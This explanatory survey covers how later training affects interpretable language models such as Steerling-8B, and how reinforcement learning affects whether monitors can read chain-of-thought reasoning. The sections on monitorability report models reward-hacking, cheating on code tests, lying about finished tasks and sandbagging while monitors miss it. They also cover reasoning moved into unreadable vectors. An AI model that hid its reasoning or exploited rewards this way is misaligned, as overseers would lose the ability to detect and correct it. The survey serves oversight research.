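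Ismail and colleagues trace concepts back to the prompt by gradually changing each input token from a blank mask to the real token and adding up the effect on a concept's activation. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this method might show that "Dallas" activated a concept for Texas, but not how the layers got from the city to the state. Finding that step would require studying Steerling's transformer much as Arora and colleagues studied Llama.

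## Whether later training undoes the structure

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B in three stages. Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens, mostly web text. Mid-training added 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code, and instruction tuning taught the model to answer requests. Madsen and colleagues measured the model's legibility after each stage. Their measurements are probably the most detailed public record of a readable language model under long training.

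| Measure | Better | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The bypass argument predicts that further training will move computation out of the concepts and into the leftover term. In Steerling, concept contribution instead rose at every stage, although Guide Labs discouraged use of the leftover term throughout. The named concepts also matched their labels slightly better at each stage. Concept loss stayed at 0.002, but a module could reach that value without recognizing any concepts. The exception is independence loss, which measures how much the named and unnamed concepts overlap. It rose late in pretraining, fell in mid-training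 and rose again in instruction tuning.

### Overlap late in pretraining

Guide Labs tested the model after every 50 billion tokens of pretraining. Concept contribution dipped at first, then climbed from 0.62 to 0.85. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the run, then declined. Independence loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7.

Madsen and colleagues blame two gradual changes in training. One was the typical share of hidden tokens that Steerling had to restore, which rose from 20% to 80% over the run. In the final third, the model therefore usually had to identify the concepts in a text from less than half of its tokens.

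Guide Labs also reduced how often it replaced the predicted values of the named concepts with correct labels, reaching half the time by the midpoint of the run. The unnamed concepts have no labels, so Guide Labs replaced their output with whatever part of the hidden state the named labels left unexplained. It reduced this help more slowly, reaching half only at the end of the run. Madsen and colleagues think the two sets of concepts came to carry the same information as the text and the help were reduced.

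Their evidence is that independence loss rose during these changes. Timing alone is weak evidence, and the timing here doesn't fit perfectly. The substitution rate for named concepts had been constant since the midpoint, so it can't explain a rise that began later. Independence loss was also 1.907 when pretraining ended. If that figure is comparable with the peak of 2.7, the loss had already dropped considerably while the model was receiving the least text.

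Guide Labs later tested how heavy masking affects capability by training the finished model for another 10 billion tokens. The model scored 28.0% on MMLU, the exam benchmark, when about 80% of tokens were hidden during this training, and 41.6% when the hidden share was drawn evenly from a range of low to high values. The published comparison doesn't include independence loss.

Guide Labs had tested its training choices on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, using at most 30 billion tokens, a fortieth of the number used to pretrain Steerling. Madsen and colleagues write that the overlap was not visible at that scale. However, the published trials tracked contribution and alignment, not independence loss, so they could hardly have revealed it. The scaling experiment did measure independence loss, but it did not use the rising share of hidden tokens.

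Many concepts were also hard to control after pretraining. Guide Labs tested 72 of them by adding their directions to earlier layers. A third never became active, and most of these occur less often in text. They failed because the model had never encountered such changes and so hadn't learned to respond to them, not because long training had damaged it.

### What mid-training repaired

Guide Labs made several changes at once in mid-training. It returned to an even spread of masking rates and reduced the substitution of correct labels to zero, so that by the end the model relied entirely on its own concept values. It dropped parts of the leftover term at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1. It also introduced the limit of 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per prediction. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether pretraining had already limited the named concepts to 16 or had no limit, so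 we can be sure the new limit was stricter only for the unnamed ones.

The independence loss, which had ignored the leftover term, gained a second part:

½ × overlap(named, unnamed) + ½ × overlap(named, leftover)

The second part penalizes the leftover term for duplicating a named concept.

Steerling's independence loss fell by 19%, from 1.907 to 1.546, while contribution and alignment rose slightly. The model also improved on all seven benchmarks that Guide Labs compared, so the repair did not obviously reduce its capability. But we can't tell which change reduced the overlap. Independence loss fell much further in the small diffusion models during a similar final phase without the two-part loss, so the two-part loss may have done little to reduce Steerling's overlap.

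**Steering practice** taught the model to respond when someone adds a concept's direction to its layers. Guide Labs labelled about 400 million tokens individually, so that it knew which words expressed a concept and not just which passage contained it. It then added the concept's direction at those words and trained the model with two extra losses:

L_respond = average of −log(activation of the added concept)

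L_express = average of −log(total probability of words typical of the concept)

Suppose Guide Labs adds "football" at a hidden word. The first loss is about 2.3 if the concept's activation is 0.1, and about 0.1 if the activation is 0.9. The second loss is low if the model gives most of its probability to words such as "goal" and "match". Without the second loss, the concept could become active and still have little effect on the text.

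The practice took up four short periods near the start of mid-training. To measure its effect, Guide Labs compared two runs of 10 billion tokens, one with practice and one without. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for how well it read.

| Model | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| Short run without practice | 1.208 | 0.989 |
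| Short run with practice | 1.244 | 1.139 |
| After full mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 |

The short runs suggest that ordinary mid-training did most to strengthen the concepts, while practice mainly kept the writing from getting worse. Even after full mid-training, steering gave a combined score of 1.148, about the same as the 1.156 Guide Labs got from the pretrained model by describing the concept in the prompt.

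The practice also makes the alignment scores harder to interpret. The loss for expressing a concept, unlike the pretraining losses, directly rewards a match between the concept's direction and suitable words, so some of the small gain in alignment may come from training on something close to the test.

### What instruction tuning changed

For instruction tuning, Guide Labs used a public collection of conversations that its labelling model had annotated with concepts. It kept the concept, reconstruction and independence losses but applied them only to the final answer in each conversation. It turned off steering practice and did not substitute correct labels.

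Independence loss rose by 85%, to 2.863, above its pretraining peak. Madsen and colleagues write that the loss decreased, but this is probably a slip, because their table shows a rise and they conclude in the same sentence that the named and unnamed concepts overlapped more. They don't know why the measures moved in different directions. They suggest that the concepts in an answer may be harder to predict because they differ from those in the question, and that the concepts may be clearer in the output because answers tend to be direct.

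Two other explanations are consistent with the formulas. One is that unnamed concepts came to duplicate named ones and replaced part of the leftover term. Suppose "football" adds 4 to the score for "goal" and the leftover term adds 1, so contribution is 80%. If an unnamed concept that is active in the same passages as "football" then adds that 1 point instead, contribution rises to 100%, and overlap also rises. Alignment doesn't change, because it depends only on the directions of the named concepts. Turning off "football" would remove 4 of the 5 points in both cases, but in the second case the remaining point would come from a near-copy of "football".

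The losses could encourage this duplication. If the labelling model misses a reference to football that Steerling recognizes, the named football concept still becomes active. But the reconstruction loss relies on the labels, so it trains the unnamed concepts to represent football too. If the labelling model misses more concepts in conversations than in web text, instruction tuning would increase the duplication even with every legibility loss on.

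The other explanation involves no new duplication. Apart from the details of averaging over batches, independence loss is

(N − 1) × average of cᵢⱼ²

where N is the number of hidden tokens in a batch and cᵢⱼ is the covariance between dimension i of the named part and dimension j of the unnamed part. Covariance depends on the size of two quantities as well as on how closely they are related. If both parts double in size, each covariance is four times as large and the loss is 16 times as large, even though the correlation is the same.

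Growth of about 17% in both parts would explain the whole rise in independence loss, since 1.17⁴ is about 1.87. If the leftover term stayed the same size, that growth would also raise contribution from 0.876 to about 0.89, close to the measured 0.893. This match may be a coincidence, but the published figures don't establish that the concepts became more closely related. A measure based on correlation would help settle this. The formula also makes the loss hard to compare between tests that use different numbers of hidden tokens.

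Whether later training undoes the structure matters to users because Guide Labs offers them the tuned model. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a platform that runs on the instruction-tuned Steerling-8B and lets people trace the model's output. Madsen and colleagues give steering scores for the model after pretraining and mid-training, but not after instruction tuning.

Steerling's training also stopped at supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Guide Labs didn't apply reinforcement learning, so Steerling provides no evidence about what happens when a model is trained to maximize reward. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future rewards could depend on which concepts a model uses to decide, which would put pressure directly on the readable part. A loan model penalized for using "postcode" might stop relying on postcodes, or it might carry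 the same information in an unnamed concept. Similarly, when a monitor penalized the written reasoning of OpenAI's coding model, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

The record also doesn't cover what happens when a customer fine-tunes Steerling on private data with only the ordinary language modelling loss. Outsiders would struggle to test this with the original release, because Guide Labs left out the training code and asked anyone interested in fine-tuning to get in touch.

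### Fine-tuning other readable models

Few studies have tested how later training affects other readable designs, and none appears to have done so for weight-sparse transformers. A single ordinary training step would update their zero weights too, filling in most of the missing connections. To keep the model sparse, a developer would have to keep enforcing the limit on nonzero weights during fine-tuning. Even then, the remaining connections could take on new roles, and any circuit that people had already traced might need tracing again.

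Two studies add sparse structure to already-trained models. Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. They aim for any mixture of sparse and dense layers to predict text well. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training existing models so that their attention layers use fewer connections. In GPT-2, the new attention patterns matched the old ones better than chance, but only to a limited extent. Later training can therefore make a model easier to read, but the resulting circuits are partly new and may not explain how the original model worked.

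Concept bottlenecks have received more attention, mostly in small image and medical models that learn new tasks one after another. Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026), in *CI-CBM*, study image classifiers that must learn new classes without access to the old photographs. Before each update, their method records the old concepts' values on the new images, then penalizes changes to those values. It also has to remind the final layer what the old classes looked like, which it does by shifting features from a similar new class:

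imitation old feature = new feature − average for new class + average for old class

If a feature averages 5 in photographs of gulls and 2 in photographs of sparrows, subtracting the difference of 3 turns a gull photograph with a value of 6 into an imitation sparrow with a value of 3. On seven datasets, this approach performed about as well as opaque models and was 36% more accurate on average than earlier readable ones. However, the layers that feed the concepts stay frozen after the first task, while all of Steerling's layers can change.

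A concept can also drift while accuracy stays high. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) describes this in ordinary image classifiers, which may shift their attention from a bird's beak to the leaves behind it as they learn new tasks. Earlier remedies stored a map of the image regions the model relied on and penalized later changes, which preserved any existing reliance on the leaves. The paper's method instead uses a language model to list features such as "curved beak" and a separate image model to locate them, so the standard doesn't depend on the classifier's earlier mistakes.

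A concept bottleneck that preserves its old values could have the same problem, because it would preserve any leakage too. Javadi and colleagues' method is partly protected because it also compares the concepts with scores from a separate model that matches images and text. Steerling's labels provide a similar outside standard for its named concepts, but its unnamed concepts have none.

Cho and Li (2026), in *Tree of Concepts*, avoid the need for new human labels in medical records by defining each concept with fixed rules from a small decision tree. They then train a model to predict those concepts from the patient's data. Later updates can change how the model predicts or uses a concept, but not the rule that defines it, so a hospital can check the concepts against the rules after every update. This is practical for tables of measurements, but few of Steerling's 33,732 named concepts could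 be defined by a short rule about the input.

Structure that no training loss protects may be less durable. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) examines mixture-of-experts models in which some experts, or groups of neurons, had come to specialize in Hebrew or English. After further training on text with more Hebrew, 127 of the 128 experts in one version of the Nemotron model were used about equally for both languages. In a Qwen model, 41 of 128 were still used more for one language. Nobody had designed these experts to be readable, and sharing them between languages may have been useful. But anyone who had interpreted the Nemotron model by which language each expert specialized in would have had to redo that work.

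## Whether reinforcement learning makes written reasoning harder to read

Written reasoning usually has no loss term to keep it readable either. When developers train a model to reason, they typically reward correct results and don't grade the reasoning text.

The text might stay readable anyway. Models learn ordinary language in pretraining and need to write out steps to solve hard problems. A reward that doesn't depend on wording gives them no incentive to write those steps in any other language.

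A model's written reasoning only has to be usable by the model itself. Ordinary language is wordy, so abbreviating can increase the model's reward if long reasoning is penalized or has to fit in a limited space. Random variation in the training updates could also gradually change how the model uses a word, and nothing in the reward would correct that.

### Readable, useful and faithful text

Suppose a model ranks job applicants and favours those from one university. In its reasoning, it writes, "Both are strong, but the first has more experience." Anyone can read that sentence, but a monitor can't use it to detect the bias, and it doesn't reflect how the model made the choice.

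Reasoning can also have some of these three properties without the others. Reasoning in French may contain everything a monitor needs, but a monitor that doesn't know French can't use it. And if the model wrote "good university" only after its internal layers had determined which applicant it would choose, a monitor could detect the bias even though the sentence played no part in the decision. For this reason, *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, tested whether monitors could make correct predictions and did not require the text to be faithful.

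### OpenAI's tests

The study used three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change influenced the model. A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. If the model correctly works out the speed of a decaying particle, it almost certainly used one of three methods from relativity, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning. In an outcome-property test, researchers can check the behaviour independently. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find signs of cheating in the reasoning.

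Guan and colleagues scored monitors with

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of other cases not flagged)

A monitor that flags everything has a g-mean² of 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, which matters because models misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of cheating and 1% of honest work. Its g-mean² is 0.98 whether half of all attempts are cheating or only one in a thousand is, but the share of its flags that are correct falls from 99% in the first case to 9% in the second.

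Intervention tests need a correction because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. If the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers. A monitor therefore gets the maximum score on the first factor if it flags at least that share of them.

Across 13 evaluations, a monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and answers. The reasoning monitor did badly where the model had little need to reason. In one set of tasks, for example, the model's tools failed and it could simply lie about finishing the job, and some of its reasoning contained no sign of the lie.

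The researchers also checked whether their tests would detect a loss of monitorability. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its reasoning became much shorter and eventually included single filler words such as "Weasel", and its scores dropped sharply. When they penalized only three topics, scores dropped on just one of the 13 evaluations, so an average score can easily hide a narrow change.

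### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

Reinforcement learning had less effect on monitorability than many people had feared. Guan and colleagues followed early versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, through training. In both, average monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through training for Codex Max. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and these changes largely followed the length of their reasoning.

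Scores for o3 fell on three of the simpler evaluations. In two of them, this was probably because the model wrote less. The third tested whether the model deliberately underperformed, which it had almost stopped doing, so the score mostly reflected noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later released most of the test data, along with a filter that makes the scores less sensitive to such noise.

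Two training runs from one company are a small sample, but they are the most direct evidence about reinforcement learning at the scale companies used in 2025. They count against the idea that rewarding results quickly makes written reasoning unreadable. They provide little evidence about much longer training or training with a stricter length limit.

Model size was a bigger problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. All were then trained with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A larger model can do more computation per token in its activations, so it can perform equally well with less written reasoning. OpenAI found that a smaller model could often match a larger one's performance by reasoning for longer, and was then easier to monitor.

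Invented figures show the choice this gives a developer:

| Option | Problems solved | Computing per problem | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, short reasoning | 70% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 74% | 3 | 0.60 |
| Small model, very long reasoning | 71% | 3 | 0.75 |

Replacing the first option with the third keeps performance about the same but triples the compute. A developer who would have used that much compute anyway could have chosen the second option, so choosing the third lowers performance by three percentage points. This loss is the monitorability tax. OpenAI's comparison leaves out the extra time users would wait for an answer. The size of the tax is also uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

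### When monitorability improves during training

The early improvement that Guan and colleagues saw doesn't always happen. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models (1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters) on different kinds of problem, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models and several kinds of test question.

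| Training problems | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are the best results within the first 300 steps, so chance alone would make them somewhat positive. The differences between kinds of problem are more informative. Training on instruction-following problems, which require a model to obey precise constraints, improved monitorability most consistently, even when Xiong and colleagues added them after 600 steps of other training. Training on science problems made the larger model's reasoning less monitorable on code and slightly less monitorable on science. Becoming better at a task did not reliably make a model easier to monitor.

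The gains may also be less useful than they look. As monitorability rose, the models attended more to the prompt, while attention from their answers to the reasoning tended to fall. Most of the tests put a hint in the prompt, so a model that refers back to its prompt more often will do better on them even if its reasoning has no more influence on its answers.

Xiong and colleagues checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed. In the larger model, checkpoints that were easier to monitor generally did better on this test, but in the smaller model the relationship varied by subject.

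When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics, its average score reached 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, but only 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. This result may be compatible with OpenAI's, though the two seem to conflict, because OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned rather than the limit during training. A model could ramble because its training allowed it to and still become easier to monitor when asked to think for longer.

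Problem difficulty mattered more than length. Training on hard problems gave an average of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved hard problems too rarely to learn a consistent way of reasoning. It is unknown whether this carries over to models hundreds of times larger.

### Predicting which rewards do damage

Kaufmann and colleagues' framework also covers rewards for the text that don't conflict with rewards for the output. The two rewards are orthogonal if text can score highly and still describe the work the output requires, as with a reward for writing in capital letters. They are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model do work that improves the output, as when a developer rewards sound steps in a proof.

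The researchers classified rewards before training and then tested their predictions on two tasks. In one, the model inserted a hidden flaw into code. In the other, it tracked a series of coin flips to work out the final state. A strict length penalty on the coin-flip task conflicted with the output reward because the model had to use abbreviations that obscured what it was tracking. As predicted, only conflicting rewards reduced monitorability.

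This helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Some penalized text that described what the model was doing, while others penalized something harmless. Some experiments may also have stopped before the model learned to hide anything, since conflicting rewards are hard to optimize.

The coin-flip result implies that a length penalty can be harmless or damaging, depending on its strength. In a milder case, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to answer science questions correctly with less reasoning. After 200 steps, the score for its reasoning on a related test fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a 0-to-4 scale that combines clarity and completeness. Their training for informative reasoning then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Training for brevity made the reasoning less clear or less complete, but it remained readable.

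If the written reasoning gets no reward of its own, the output reward has nothing to conflict with, and the framework gives no reason to expect a loss. A small run at Google fits this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which reports that a model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant when its reasoning was hidden from the grader but fell by 61% when the grader could see it.

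However, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) found a serious problem even when the written reasoning itself was not rewarded. Models were trained with flawed rewards on three tasks. In the first, the model was told to answer within a word limit but was rewarded for exceeding it. In the second, it compared two responses that people liked equally and was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it was told to write correct code but was rewarded for programs that passed some tests and failed others.

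By the end of training, the models exploited the flaw in 87% of attempts on average. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these exploits. Its average g-mean² was 0.13, worse than flipping a coin, because it so rarely flagged anything. On the first task, a model could plan to stay within the word limit and then write three times that many words.

The two results are compatible if they differ because some bad behaviours need more reasoning than others. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the important reasoning happens in the text. A model doesn't need a written plan to use too many words or prefer one company's answers, so training could change the output directly and leave the written reasoning as it was. Writing broken code might take more planning, and the results for it varied widely between training runs, with one model scoring 0.27 with an equally large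 standard deviation.

As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt had a language model examine attempts that had earned different rewards and guess what the reward favoured. They kept the guess that most helped an untrained model score well and included it in the prompts during training. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and one model began to write "We need to produce buggy solution." Developers don't need to know about the flaw in advance, but the method doesn't fix the behaviour, since it works by telling the model what the flawed reward favours.

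### Strange vocabulary in OpenAI's models

Researchers who read o3's reasoning found words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "marinade" in places where they made little sense. In reasoning about GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. Some passages repeated the same few words over and over.

Rewarding correct answers did not cause all of this. A version of o3 from before its safety training had far fewer of the endless repetitions. But it already used some terms in unusual ways, and their meanings shifted during training.

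Some researchers think this drift happens by default when developers reward only results. They point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read. On this view, other companies' models write readable reasoning because their training also influenced how they wrote it, deliberately or by accident, as Anthropic's did when its graders could see the reasoning.

Others think o3 is an exception. Models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and several other companies write much more ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3. If reinforcement learning made strange language inevitable, these models should show it at least as much. They also object that the drift theory is hard to test if its supporters count strange text as evidence and attribute readable text to undisclosed countermeasures.

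The objection is fair, but it doesn't disprove the theory. Companies rarely disclose enough about their training for outsiders to tell the two explanations apart. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that training on results sometimes changes a model's vocabulary. A useful experiment would start several copies of one model from different points and train them with the same reward and no pressure on the text.

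Strange words may not hinder a monitor much. Guan and colleagues note that if the words hid relevant information, monitorability scores should drop. For a given length of reasoning, o3 scored about as well as Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. But all the monitors came from OpenAI and may have understood o3's vocabulary better than a person or another company's model would. A monitor from the same family as the model it checks could keep working long after people could no longer check its verdicts.

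### Control over the text

To mislead a monitor deliberately, a model would need some control over what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI measured this control in March 2026 with more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters or avoid certain words. The 13 models it tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow it, and then continued to fail.

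Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning increased its control slightly. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced control by more than a factor of ten.

OpenAI's later finding that reinforcement learning can increase control seems to conflict with this. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards, since training only on mathematics doesn't reward a model for following instructions about style. Low control isn't universal. Cheng reported in autumn 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model, and that nobody had known because the benchmark didn't exist when Google released it.

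A model's lack of control over its written reasoning gives some protection against deliberate deception, but the model can still leave things out, as Yan and Hewitt's models did without being told to.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some models are designed to reason without readable text. An ordinary model turns its final hidden state into a token, then reads that token back as input. A design called Coconut feeds the hidden state back in directly. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536. The hidden state can therefore preserve far more of the model's work, and the model needs fewer steps. But the reasoning becomes unreadable, even if training never rewards concealment.

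Researchers can recover some of the reasoning that models do in vectors rather than text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ramjee in which a probe detected bad reasoning in the vectors of a model with a hidden trigger, even when the model's output looked fine. Another approach trains a decoder to turn each vector into a written step. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and a similar design, CODI, and partly recovered the intermediate steps in mathematics problems with their own method. Mathematics is a relatively easy test because researchers know which intermediate numbers to look for, whereas they wouldn't know what to look for in an unfamiliar plan.

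A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It still writes text, but it runs the same layers several times before producing each token. Suppose a calculation needs 1,000 successive steps, each taking one layer. A 100-layer model has to pass intermediate results through its text at least nine times. If it runs those layers four times per token, it has to do so only twice.

This became a public issue in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used the technique in GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think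 without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to report changes of this kind.

OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than earlier models. Looping may be part of the reason, but better pretraining could have the same effect. OpenAI found a link between stronger base models and reasoning without text, and draganover (2026) collected further evidence for it in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

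How much models need to write down their reasoning depends on the task. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that language models still struggled to discover plans with many steps unless they wrote the steps down. But Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. If that continues, a task that requires a model to write out its plan today may not require it in a few years.

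### What companies disclose

OpenAI has reported monitorability and control over reasoning in the system cards of its leading models since GPT-5.4 Thinking. These tests measure finished models and give less warning about a new architecture, which may have abilities that the tests don't cover.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes measuring an architecture by its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of calculations a model can perform without passing through something people can read. The paper gives an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on this depth for any network. The limit applies to what a design permits, and a model may use only a small part of that depth.

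Redwood Research wants companies to have outside evaluators verify this figure for all their near-frontier models. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is a rough disclosure of this kind, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. The figure also depends on the definition of depth. The main definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) counts long-term memory that people can't read, even if the model does all its short-term reasoning in text. A model that saved vectors from one task and loaded them for the next would therefore have a high opaque depth, even if each chain of reasoning looked complete.
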